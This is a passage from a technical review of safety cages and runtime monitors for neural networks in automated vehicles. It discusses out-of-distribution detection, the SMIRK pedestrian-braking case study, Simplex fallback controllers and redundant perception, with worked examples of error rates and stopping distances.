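The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Successive frames look almost the same, so a low sun that triggers a false alarm in one will probably trigger it in the next ten. If the scores of any two frames have a correlation of 0.9, averaging four frames lowers the false alarm rate only from 5% to about 4.4%. Averaging over a longer period with more varied scenes would help more, but it suits slow changes such as gathering fog better than an object that suddenly appears.

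Henriksson's *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* suggests a similar rule, in which the vehicle would consider moving to a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop, after a run of unfamiliar frames. If frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate to 0.0125%, but the detector would flag all of the first three unfamiliar frames only 86% of the time.

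### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

These methods all treat unfamiliar input as a sign that the output will be wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested that assumption by simulating a perfect detector. They combined three collections of familiar images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones and used two types of network. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they rejected exactly those and counted the network's remaining errors.

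When the unfamiliar images showed classes the network did not know, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more errors when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as blurred pictures, and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a network classified 94% of the original images and 80% of brightened ones correctly. A detector that treats all the brightened images as unfamiliar discards four correct answers for every error it catches.

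The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends on how common those inputs are, and it could be far higher on a real road. If a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one, and 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then in a million images it makes about 60,000 errors on familiar images and 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would catch fewer than 2% of these errors. If the network made fewer errors on familiar images, the detector would catch a larger share of the total, but it would still miss every error on a familiar image.

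Even with unlimited training data, an algorithm may be unable to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs as well as possible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that train only on familiar data. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected performance approaches the best achievable as the training set grows, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar data it later meets. They proved that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and that it can be unlearnable even when they do not. It can be learnable under extra conditions, for example when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that no single detection algorithm will work everywhere.

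Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If a gap of more than some known distance τ separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But the number of examples needed may have no fixed limit unless the familiar inputs occupy a bounded region. Without a gap, the task can be unlearnable even if the two groups never overlap, because any finite training set fits infinitely many possible boundaries.

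These theorems agree with the experiments. The autoencoder perfectly separated sunny highways from city streets, which look clearly different. Images taken at dusk or in light rain blend gradually into the training conditions, so there is no gap a detector could use to separate them.

### Monitors that predict errors

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by the wrong outputs it rejects, whether the input was familiar or not. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same definition. This can change which detector engineers should choose, because the detector that is best at finding unfamiliar images is not always the best at finding errors. It also affects how they build a monitor. One of the networks in the experiments misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 treats the internal values behind those mistakes as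 normal. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images, a monitor based on the range of internal values caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, while the share of its alarms that were justified fell very slightly.

Other monitors look for signs of an error in the outputs, such as an object that vanishes for one frame or a label that flips from car to person. Disagreement between several networks can also signal an error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the internal features of a network that helps an aircraft land. Engineers first identify the features the network's answer relies on. If these are missing for a new image, the system discards the answer, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. The check misses errors where the features are present but the network computes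 the wrong position from them.

A team could also train a monitor directly on examples of the network's mistakes, but the monitor might not recognise a kind of mistake that is missing from those examples.

### What a proof can guarantee

Mathematical proof can strengthen a monitor, but existing proofs cover only part of the problem. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) addresses false alarms caused by tiny changes in lighting. For each training image, the method computes the range of values that every monitored neuron could take if each input value changed by up to a chosen Δ. If a neuron's range crosses the boundary between off and on, the monitor accepts either state. An image within Δ of a training image can therefore never trigger an alarm.

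On a laboratory race track, the method cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At 10 frames a second, the lower rate would mean a false alarm every 80 seconds. Some other monitors in the experiment raised no false alarms, but they rarely raised any alarm.

The proof guarantees that the monitor raises no alarm near the training data, but it does not guarantee that the monitor detects inputs the network was not trained for. This can be a disadvantage, because an invisible change to the pixels, like the one that made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich, may leave an image within Δ of a training image. The monitor is then certain to accept the wrong answer.

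Cheng and colleagues describe another use of proof. If a monitor checks that the values of one layer stay within known ranges, engineers can try to prove that the remaining layers never turn such values into an output defined as unsafe. This is easier than analysing the whole network, and the result holds whenever the monitor raises no alarm. The proof does not cover mistakes in the earlier layers. If those layers produce the same values for a road with a pedestrian as for an empty road, the car does not brake, even though the proof still holds.

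Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for such systems, and they propose statistical ones instead. Their measure for a classifier is its probability of error on a random demand,

G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x),

where N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) the correct one and O(x) the probability that input x occurs in use. The bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. This corresponds to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, so safety engineers can compare it with a target. To calculate it, a team has to know how often each kind of input occurs, and it knows least about the rare ones for which it wanted a detector.

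## What happened when a cage was built around a pedestrian detector?

A simulator removes part of this difficulty because its users decide what appears on the road and how often. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues used one to build SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system with a safety cage. They published the code, the images and a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the machine learning part is safe enough for a stated use. The argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York.

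SMIRK was the main product of SMILE III, the third project in the Swedish series. According to *SMILE III*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, the project aimed to develop the safety cage from the first two projects into a reference architecture and a prototype. RISE coordinated the work with engineering companies including Semcon and Infotiv.

The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

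### From the radar to the brakes

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and a conventional program calculates the time to collision from the current speeds. The process continues only if this is less than 4 seconds. For a car at 70 km/h and a stationary person, that means a distance of about 78 metres.
2. The program sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a deep network for finding objects, which the team trained to find only pedestrians. If the network finds one with a confidence above 0.448, it outputs a bounding box and the process continues.
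3. An autoencoder checks the part of the image inside the box. If its score, the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, exceeds 0.004, it vetoes braking.
4. A set of simple rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. For example, pedestrians do not fly.
5. If nothing has vetoed the detection, the car brakes with full force.

The cage consists of steps 3 and 4. Like the radar check in the earlier braking example, it can prevent needless braking but cannot detect a pedestrian the network missed. The autoencoder also depends on the network and its camera, because it examines only the part of the image the network selects.

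The team built the cage this way because of its hazard analysis. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver is still watching the road and can brake. Needless emergency braking, which the team calls ghost braking, can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. After a veto, the system therefore relies on the human driver, so this reasoning would fail in a driverless car.

### Setting up the autoencoder

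The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not detect a strange object on the road, because the background contributed far more to the score than the object did. They then tried three ways of cropping the image, and the best was to cut out the contents of the bounding box and stretch them to the average proportions of a pedestrian.

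Even then, the autoencoder could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to the training images, most of which show pedestrians further away. They compared switching the autoencoder off below 10, 20 and 30 metres. A longer cut-off made it more accurate but left the system without its protection for longer, and they chose 10 metres. At 70 km/h a car covers that distance in half a second, so emergency braking should have begun long before.

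They also added a rule that an object rejected once stays rejected. A cone rejected at 60 metres therefore cannot trigger the brakes at 9 metres, where the autoencoder is off. However, a single wrong rejection of a real person cancels automatic braking for the rest of the encounter.

### What the cage removed

The simulator offered eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The team ran 616 scenarios with each figure and 20 with each shape, and used different figures and shapes for training and testing. The developers trained the network and the autoencoder on two men and a woman, and tested them on another man and woman, with spheres and cones as the unfamiliar objects. For the final verification, engineers from Infotiv who had not helped develop the network used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, with cubes and pyramids.

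A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box was at least half of the area they covered together. Otherwise it was a false positive, even if the box contained part of a real person. The table gives the results for objects within 80 metres.

| Test | Images | False positives | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, network alone | 105,588 | 444 | 173 |
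| Developers' test, with autoencoder | 105,588 | 13 | 193 |
| Independent verification, network alone | 158,066 | 330 | 210 |
| Independent verification, with autoencoder | 158,066 | 23 | 2,972 |

In the developers' test, the autoencoder removed 431 false positives and discarded only 20 correct detections. In the verification, it removed 307 false positives but discarded 2,762 correct detections, about nine for each false positive removed.

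The ratio of nine to one depends on the mix of test images, however, nearly all of which came from scenarios with pedestrians. Subtracting the images for the three human figures from the full verification set of 208,884 leaves 1,000 from the scenarios with shapes. The network alone reported a pedestrian in 456 of those, and the autoencoder rejected every one. It also rejected 1.8% of the correctly detected pedestrians within 80 metres. The ratio would be much better on a road with many strange objects and few pedestrians.

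The same mix of images makes the network look better than it was. Its 330 false positives are only 0.21% of the images within 80 metres, but it mistook shapes for pedestrians in nearly half of the images that contained them.

### Who was rejected

The results for each figure show that the losses were very uneven. These counts cover all distances.

| Figure | Correct detections by the network | Rejected by the autoencoder | Share |
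|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |

The construction worker accounted for 92% of the losses, probably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images, which showed two men and a woman in business or casual clothes. If so, the autoencoder was rejecting unfamiliar images, as designed. The network had recognised the worker correctly, but the cage overruled it. This is an example of the problem Guérin and colleagues described, in which a detector of unfamiliar inputs discards correct answers. The error matters all the more because road workers spend more time on the road than most pedestrians.

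All the rejections occurred within 50 metres, where there is the least time to react. The paper gives both 2,972 and 2,927 as the number of missed pedestrians in this range. The second figure is the sum of the 165 that the network alone missed and the 2,762 more that the autoencoder rejected.

### Did SMIRK meet its requirements?

The verification team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. One requirement allowed false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. The network alone failed it, with 0.21%, but adding the safety cage, an autoencoder, reduced the figure to 0.015%. Another requirement allowed the system to miss pedestrians in up to 7% of images within 50 metres. The autoencoder raised the share of misses almost eighteenfold, from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still less than half the limit.

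An average over all pedestrians can also hide a failure for one group. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. Every figure went through the same scenarios, so the construction worker should appear in about 30,700 of the images within 50 metres. The 2,546 rejections alone then give him a miss rate of about 8%, which is much higher than the children's and above the limit.

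The paper also limits repeated misses, but it gives two different limits. Its list of requirements allows the system to miss a pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images, while its results use a limit of 3%. The autoencoder raised the share of such sequences from 0.13% to 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

If misses had been independent from image to image, about 0.4% of the sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure is about six times as high, so misses tended to come in runs. Waiting for the next image therefore helps less than the average miss rate suggests, even without the rule that a rejected object stays rejected.

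### Driving tests in the simulator

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. They chose these from 2,430 possible combinations of six variables, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's appearance, aiming to include every pair of values at least once. In all 25, SMIRK started braking as soon as the radar indicated an imminent collision, and it avoided 23 of the collisions.

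In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. They collided after about a second, and the car had hardly slowed. A second of hard braking should have slowed it much more, so the radar may have reported the danger late. The test would not have revealed this, because it measured the braking delay only from when the radar reported the danger.

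SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. The team also repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes to the distances, speeds and angles, and SMIRK passed again. The network took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and a maximum of 52, within the required limit of 100.

These tests were too few to expose the problem with the construction worker, who appeared in eight runs (four scenarios and their four repeats). If the autoencoder wrongly rejected him 8% of the time, and one image decided each run, all eight would still succeed about half the time.

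### How far the results carry over to real roads

The tests provide good evidence that a cage can stop a network from mistaking simple shapes for people, but little about the objects that cause needless braking on real roads, such as animals, road signs or a life-size picture of a person on an advertisement. Nothing appears in the simulator unless a script adds it, and the scenery hardly changes apart from moving clouds. The team also found that the network had to be trained on images of cylinders to learn to tell shapes from people. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of variety limits what simulated images can show, and leave open how a team should specify the objects that a detector must learn to ignore.

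The radar was also simplified. All pedestrians produced the same signature, and all shapes produced another, simpler one. The team accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests.

The rejection of the construction worker is more likely to carry over to real roads, because it does not depend on a quirk of the simulator. Real pedestrians vary far more than eight computer figures, and any monitor that rejects unfamiliar images may reject people whose clothing or posture is rare in its training data. More varied training images would probably reduce the problem, but the study did not test this. The 8% comes from one figure in one setting, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen on a real road.

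The safety case also covers only the machine learning part. RISE states in the project's public repository that the team assumed the rest of the development complied with ISO 26262, and that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle under any circumstances.

### Later use

Researchers have since reused SMIRK's images, but apparently no one has independently replicated the results for its cage. *Comparing Optical Flow and Deep Learning to Enable Computationally Efficient Traffic Event* (2024) used all 5,028 scenarios to test methods for recognising when a pedestrian crosses the road. Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *PCICF*, found the images not representative enough of city junctions because they never show more than one pedestrian. They built an extended set, MoreSMIRK, with 104 crossing patterns and up to three people from each side. Neither study tested the autoencoder, so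 it remains unknown how the cage would perform when several people cross at once.

Halmstad University's *SMILE IV* describes a successor project in which the Swedish partners adapt the safety architecture to transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces. The project is scheduled to run from September 2023 to November 2026.

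## How can a cage limit what a network's output makes the system do?

SMIRK's autoencoder rejected the construction worker because his image was unusual, although the network had recognised him correctly. A cage can avoid this kind of error by checking the network's command instead of its input. It accepts any command, however unusual, that still leaves the system a way to reach safety. Engineers have worked with this idea, called the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s.

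### A simple controller behind a complex one

Simplex began as a way to make software upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty update could halt production. Simplex lets engineers replace software on a running machine, with a trusted safety controller ready to take over. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

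Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs. One is fast, but nobody can verify it, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

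A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the command would leave the system stable enough for the simple controller to manage. The cage rejects any command that might break this condition and accepts all others.

The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions where the secondary controller can keep it stable. Crenshaw (2008) writes in a doctoral thesis that the combination keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other.

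The team still has to verify the simple parts, much as in ASIL decomposition. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the team has assumed.

### When the simple controller must take over

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this condition exactly. Let f(s, a) be the state that the system reaches one time step after state s if it carries out command a. Let β(s) be the simple controller's command in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states with two properties:

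R ∩ U = ∅, and if s ∈ R, then f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

R contains no unsafe state, and a system in R stays there under the simple controller. The cage must switch to the simple controller whenever the network's command a would take the system out of R, that is, when f(s, a) ∉ R.

Suppose that the simple controller of a car only brakes, with a deceleration b of 6 m/s², and that the brakes take hold after a delay t of 0.5 seconds. At a speed v of 20 m/s (72 km/h), the distance the car needs to stop before a fixed obstacle is

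v × t + v² / (2b) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

If the cage decides every half second and the obstacle is 55 metres away, it can let the network hold the car's speed until the next decision, because 45 metres will then remain. It must reject a command to accelerate by 2 m/s². The car would cover 10.25 metres in that half second and reach 21 m/s. It would then need 47.25 metres to stop, but only 44.75 would remain.

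Phan and colleagues describe three ways to carry out this check. The cage can simulate the next time step, if it has an exact model of the system. It can calculate every state the system could reach within the step and see whether any lies outside R. Or engineers can shrink R in advance by the greatest distance any command could move the system in one step, and have the cage switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller region. The last method needs the least computing but takes control from the network more often than necessary.

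A weak or overcautious simple controller has a small recoverable region, so it takes over often. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, therefore use formal verification to calculate the region and design the switching to keep the advanced controller active as long as possible. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing designs for guaranteeing safety only eventually and only over a small region, and proposes simple controllers that also recover the system by a deadline.

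### Returning control to the network

In the original architecture, the simple controller stays in charge after a switch. That is acceptable for a rare software bug, but a network may give one bad command and then work well for hours. Phan and colleagues' design returns control to the network when a simulation predicts that the network will not trigger another switch within a set number of time steps, or when the system is far enough from the switching boundary. Both conditions are stricter than the condition for the network to stay in control, which keeps the system from switching back and forth between controllers.

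They also retrain the network while the simple controller is in control, and found that the results depend heavily on the training method. They trained networks for a million time steps to balance a simulated pendulum, then tested each from 1,000 random starting positions. In one version, the training program replaced every unrecoverable command with the simple controller's command and let the network learn from the replacement. These networks gave at least one unrecoverable command in every test run. In the other version, the networks received a penalty for their own unrecoverable commands, and they gave none in any test run. The first version probably did worse because a network that sees only the corrected command never learns that its own was bad.

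### Proving safety piece by piece

A vehicle usually has several controllers, for example one that chooses destinations and one that steers. If each has an advanced and a simple version, n controllers can run in 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten controllers. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) avoid analysing every combination by giving each component a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. If one component guarantees property q whenever p holds, and another always guarantees p, together they always guarantee q.

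They applied this to a small simulated rover that visits a series of targets and must never run out of power. It has no map, so the only sure way to reach a charging station is to retrace its path to the last one. The mission planner's contract guarantees that the battery always holds enough energy for this. The contract assumes that the navigation component can drive the rover back using at most (1 + ε) times the energy F spent since leaving the station, where ε allows for errors in steering and position. The navigation component's contract guarantees this limit.

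The planner can now calculate its switching rule without any knowledge of how navigation works. It must turn back when the battery level B satisfies

B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + ε) × F.

Here E₁ is the most energy the rover can use before the planner's next decision, E₂ is the energy needed to turn around, and E₃ is the energy needed to retrace the last stretch. On a scale where a full battery is 100, they were 2.032, 1.524 and 2.032, so the rover turns back when its remaining charge is only about 5.6 more than the charge it has used since leaving the station.

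The planner and navigation must also switch together, because only navigation's simple controller, which retraces the path, meets the energy guarantee. When the planner switches to recharging, a direct signal makes navigation switch to that controller.

In the simulation, the rover turned back at a battery level of 29.07 and reached the station with 0.07 left. The rule wasted almost no energy, but the simulation assumed no errors and set ε to zero. A return trip that used 0.3% more energy than predicted would have drained the battery, so a real rover would need a realistic ε to be safe. Phan and colleagues also proved that the rover never hits an obstacle if obstacles stand still and the rover can stop instantly.

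This method works even though a deep learning component has no contract of its own. A team can write one contract for the network, the simple controller and the switch as a unit, and prove that the unit meets it without knowing anything about the network.

### Limiting the output

A cage does not have to take control away completely. It can leave the network in charge and restrict its commands, for example by setting a minimum amount of braking. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, tested this on networks that follow another car on a motorway. The network's output y runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), and the car carries out

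y = min(y_network, y_cage).

If the network outputs 0.2 and the cage requires −0.5 or lower, the car brakes at −0.5. If the network already brakes at −0.8, the cage changes nothing.

The limits depend on time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the difference in their speeds, and time headway, which is the gap divided by the rear car's speed. The cage needs both because two cars travelling 15 metres apart at 30 m/s will not collide if they hold their speeds, but the rear car has only half a second of headway if the front car brakes.

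The networks learned by imitating a simulated driver for about two hours on dry roads, with no emergency braking. One had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the other had a single layer of 10. The researchers deliberately made the smaller network poor so the cage would have something to correct. They then drove each configuration for ten simulated hours on roads with varying grip, behind a car that braked hard about once an hour.

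| Configuration | Collisions | Commands changed by the cage | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network with cage | 0 | 0 | 23.8 m |
| Shallow network without cage | 6 | – | 0 m |
| Shallow network with cage | 0 | 360 | 7.3 m |
| Shallow network, retrained, with cage | 0 | 198 | 13.1 m |

Without the cage, the shallow network began to slow down in an emergency, then received inputs unlike its training data and accelerated into the car in front. The cage prevented every collision and acted for only 14.4 seconds in ten hours. Kuutti and colleagues then added the cage's corrections to the training data, which nearly halved the number of interventions.

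The test is small, since ten hours contain only about ten emergencies. A cage that failed in one emergency out of five would handle ten in a row about 11% of the time. The deep network's perfect record provides no evidence about the cage, because the cage never acted. The researchers tuned the limits to avoid collisions with few interventions instead of deriving them from a recoverable region, so no proof covers the situations they left out.

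Limiting a network's output does not require a second controller that can do the whole job, and it disturbs the system less than switching to one. But it works best when changing the output in one direction is clearly safer, as braking is when the only danger is ahead. If a network is steering around an obstacle and the cage adds hard braking, the car may skid onto a path that neither the network nor the cage would have produced alone. Kuutti's cage controlled only the accelerator and the brake.

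### When the cage misjudges the gap

In these tests the cage knew the distance to the car in front, and the study describes no sensing errors. Suppose that the cage in the earlier example overestimates the gap to a fixed obstacle by 10 metres. If it brakes at the last possible moment, when it measures 43.3 metres, the real gap is only 33.3. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes take hold and has 23.3 left. It hits the obstacle at

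√(20² − 2 × 6 × 23.3) ≈ 11 m/s,

or about 39 km/h. For an overestimate of e metres, the impact speed is √(2be), whatever the original speed, provided the car was going faster than that to begin with. Even an error of 1 metre means an impact at 3.5 m/s.

An error about the road has a similar effect. If the surface is slippery and the car can decelerate at only 3 m/s² instead of 6, it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s even though the cage measured the gap perfectly. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but the car will then brake earlier and more often. If the obstacle is missing from the cage's data, no margin helps, and the car hits it at the full 20 m/s.

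The main objection to a cage on the output is that the proof of safety starts from a known state, and in traffic that state usually comes from the perception network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "unassuredly guarded".

### Checking detections with geometry

One way is to give the cage its own, simpler perception. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of automated vehicles with public investigation reports. In each, the system failed to detect or ignored something in its path. In one, the perception system disregarded a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of her.

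To avoid a collision, a car has to detect, but not identify, an obstacle and measure how far away it is. This is much easier than detecting pedestrians, and a conventional program can do it with LiDAR. Bansal and colleagues used an existing program called Depth Clustering, which separates points on the ground from points above it and groups those above it into objects. It took 40 milliseconds per scan on one core of an embedded processor.

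Because the program follows fixed geometric rules, the researchers could work out which obstacles it is certain to find. Under stated conditions, it detects every obstacle whose height h and distance x satisfy

h ≥ kx + m,

where k and m depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If the network misses such an obstacle and the car is on course to hit it, the safety layer brakes.

The same formula gives a safe top speed. If k = 0.01 and m = 0.1 metres, values chosen only for illustration, the program finds anything at least 60 centimetres high from 50 metres away. With the delay and brakes of the earlier example, the car can stop within 50 metres from about 78 km/h. If it must also stop for objects 30 centimetres high, which the program finds only from 20 metres, its safe top speed falls to about 46 km/h.

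This makes the cage independent of the network, at least for stationary obstacles. The guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the road, obstacles too low for the formula, or a faulty LiDAR. It also doesn't ensure that braking was necessary, and geometry alone cannot distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block.

### Letting the cage use the network's output

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) showed that such caution can cause unnecessary braking. The geometric check has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. The 2026 design takes lane positions from the network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest.

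The researchers compared three systems in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs each in two scenarios. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in own lane: routes finished | Obstacle in next lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes finished |
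|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both cages prevented every collision in the first scenario. In the second, where nothing was in the way, Perception Simplex stopped the car in nine runs out of ten. Lane information reduced this to three. When Synergistic Simplex finished the route, it took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone.

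Bansal and colleagues proved when a cage may take data from a network. The cage may use a function that neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it, but not an earlier processing step on which obstacle detection relies, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the network and the cage. The guarantee of Perception Simplex still holds if only obstacle detection fails.

The guarantee lapses if lane detection fails at the same time. The cage might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and merely release the accelerator, where Perception Simplex would have braked. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a cage, and f₃ the probability that the lane error also misleads the cage. When both functions are wrong, the probability of an accident is f₁ for Perception Simplex and

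f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂ × f₃

for Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but it depends heavily on f₃. With f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = 0.9, the risk for Perception Simplex is 10%. For Synergistic Simplex it is 18% if f₃ is 0.1 and 83% if f₃ is 0.9, which is close to the 91% without any cage.

Lane and obstacle detection are also more likely to fail together than the term "independent" implies. In the experiment, one network computed both from the same camera and LiDAR data. Neither result depends on the other, but glare or an unfamiliar road could cause errors in both. The tests did not examine this because they assumed correct lanes, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

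### Monitoring behaviour and unfamiliar input together

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany developed the Connected Dependability Cage, which has separate monitors for behaviour and unfamiliar scenes, in several steps. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version, built for a parcel delivery van, that had only the behaviour monitor. This monitor calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering angle. If the LiDAR detects anything inside the zone, or a camera image is too blurred to trust, the van makes an emergency stop. A remote driver then looks at the sensor data and decides how the van should continue.

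On a test track, the team drove the van towards a stationary obstacle at roughly 5 to 20 km/h. They adjusted the safe zone until the van always stopped at least 1 metre short, and filtered out stray LiDAR points until the van could complete several laps without a needless stop. These were adjustments to a prototype, so they provide little evidence about other obstacles or speeds.

The newer *Connected Dependability Cage* compares several perception networks' results inside the safe zone. If they disagree by more than a set tolerance, the system excludes the inconsistent network or stops. A second monitor uses methods such as autoencoders to detect unfamiliar scenes, and should then switch the car from the networks to a simpler program that groups LiDAR points and recognises shapes by fixed rules.

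The researchers tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, they fixed a poster of a car to a box. The camera network classified the poster as a truck while the LiDAR network recognised no vehicle, and this disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In the other scene, a person lay on the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the second monitor stopped the car. After the team retrained the system on the recorded images, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

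The team reports no error rates for these demonstrations and has not yet tested the switch to the simpler program, which would let the car keep moving. The comparison also raises no alarm when both networks make the same mistake. Once retraining stops the monitor from raising an alarm about people lying on the road, the car's safety in that situation depends on the network recognising them every time.

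### When stopping is dangerous

Each of these cages for road vehicles responds to danger by braking, which can cause a collision from behind. If two cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake equally hard, and the rear driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the rear car will hit the front one when it brakes hard to a stop, unless the gap is at least 30 metres. The braking rule above doesn't account for this, because its set U of unsafe states includes only collisions with an obstacle ahead, and a proof about the recoverable region covers only the states in U. If engineers add collisions from behind to U, the recoverable region shrinks, and with a lorry 15 metres behind, a controller that only brakes hard may have no safe option left.

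An emergency stop can also leave a vehicle stuck. In the delivery project's planned scenario, a narrow stretch of road triggers an emergency stop, and only a human can release the brake. The remote driver switches the van to a slower mode with a smaller safe zone, which lets it pass. This works if such stops are rare. If each van stopped needlessly once every two hours and the driver needed two minutes to deal with each stop, sixty vans would take up all of one driver's time, and a van stranded on a railway crossing might have to wait for help.

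Some systems cannot stop safely. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can fly it, so the Boeing 777 has a complete second controller. The 1995 design by Sha and colleagues includes a safety controller specifically for machines that do not fail safely by themselves. The fallback in the newer *Connected Dependability Cage* is meant to let a driverless car continue under restricted conditions or come to a controlled stop.

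A cage can also request a better plan from the network before intervening. In a second experiment with Synergistic Simplex, the cage sent the position of the missed obstacle to the planning software, which could then plan a lane change. The car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. The request helps only if the planner reacts before the car enters the braking zone, so the cage still needs its own emergency response.

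## How much can redundant components gain if they fail on the same inputs?

Engineers can also give the car a second or third network, which may detect a pedestrian that the first one misses. The benefit depends on how the system combines the networks' answers and how often the networks are wrong about the same scene.

### Three ways to combine the answers

Suppose each network misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 1% of scenes without one. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so an error by one network does not change the probability of an error by another.

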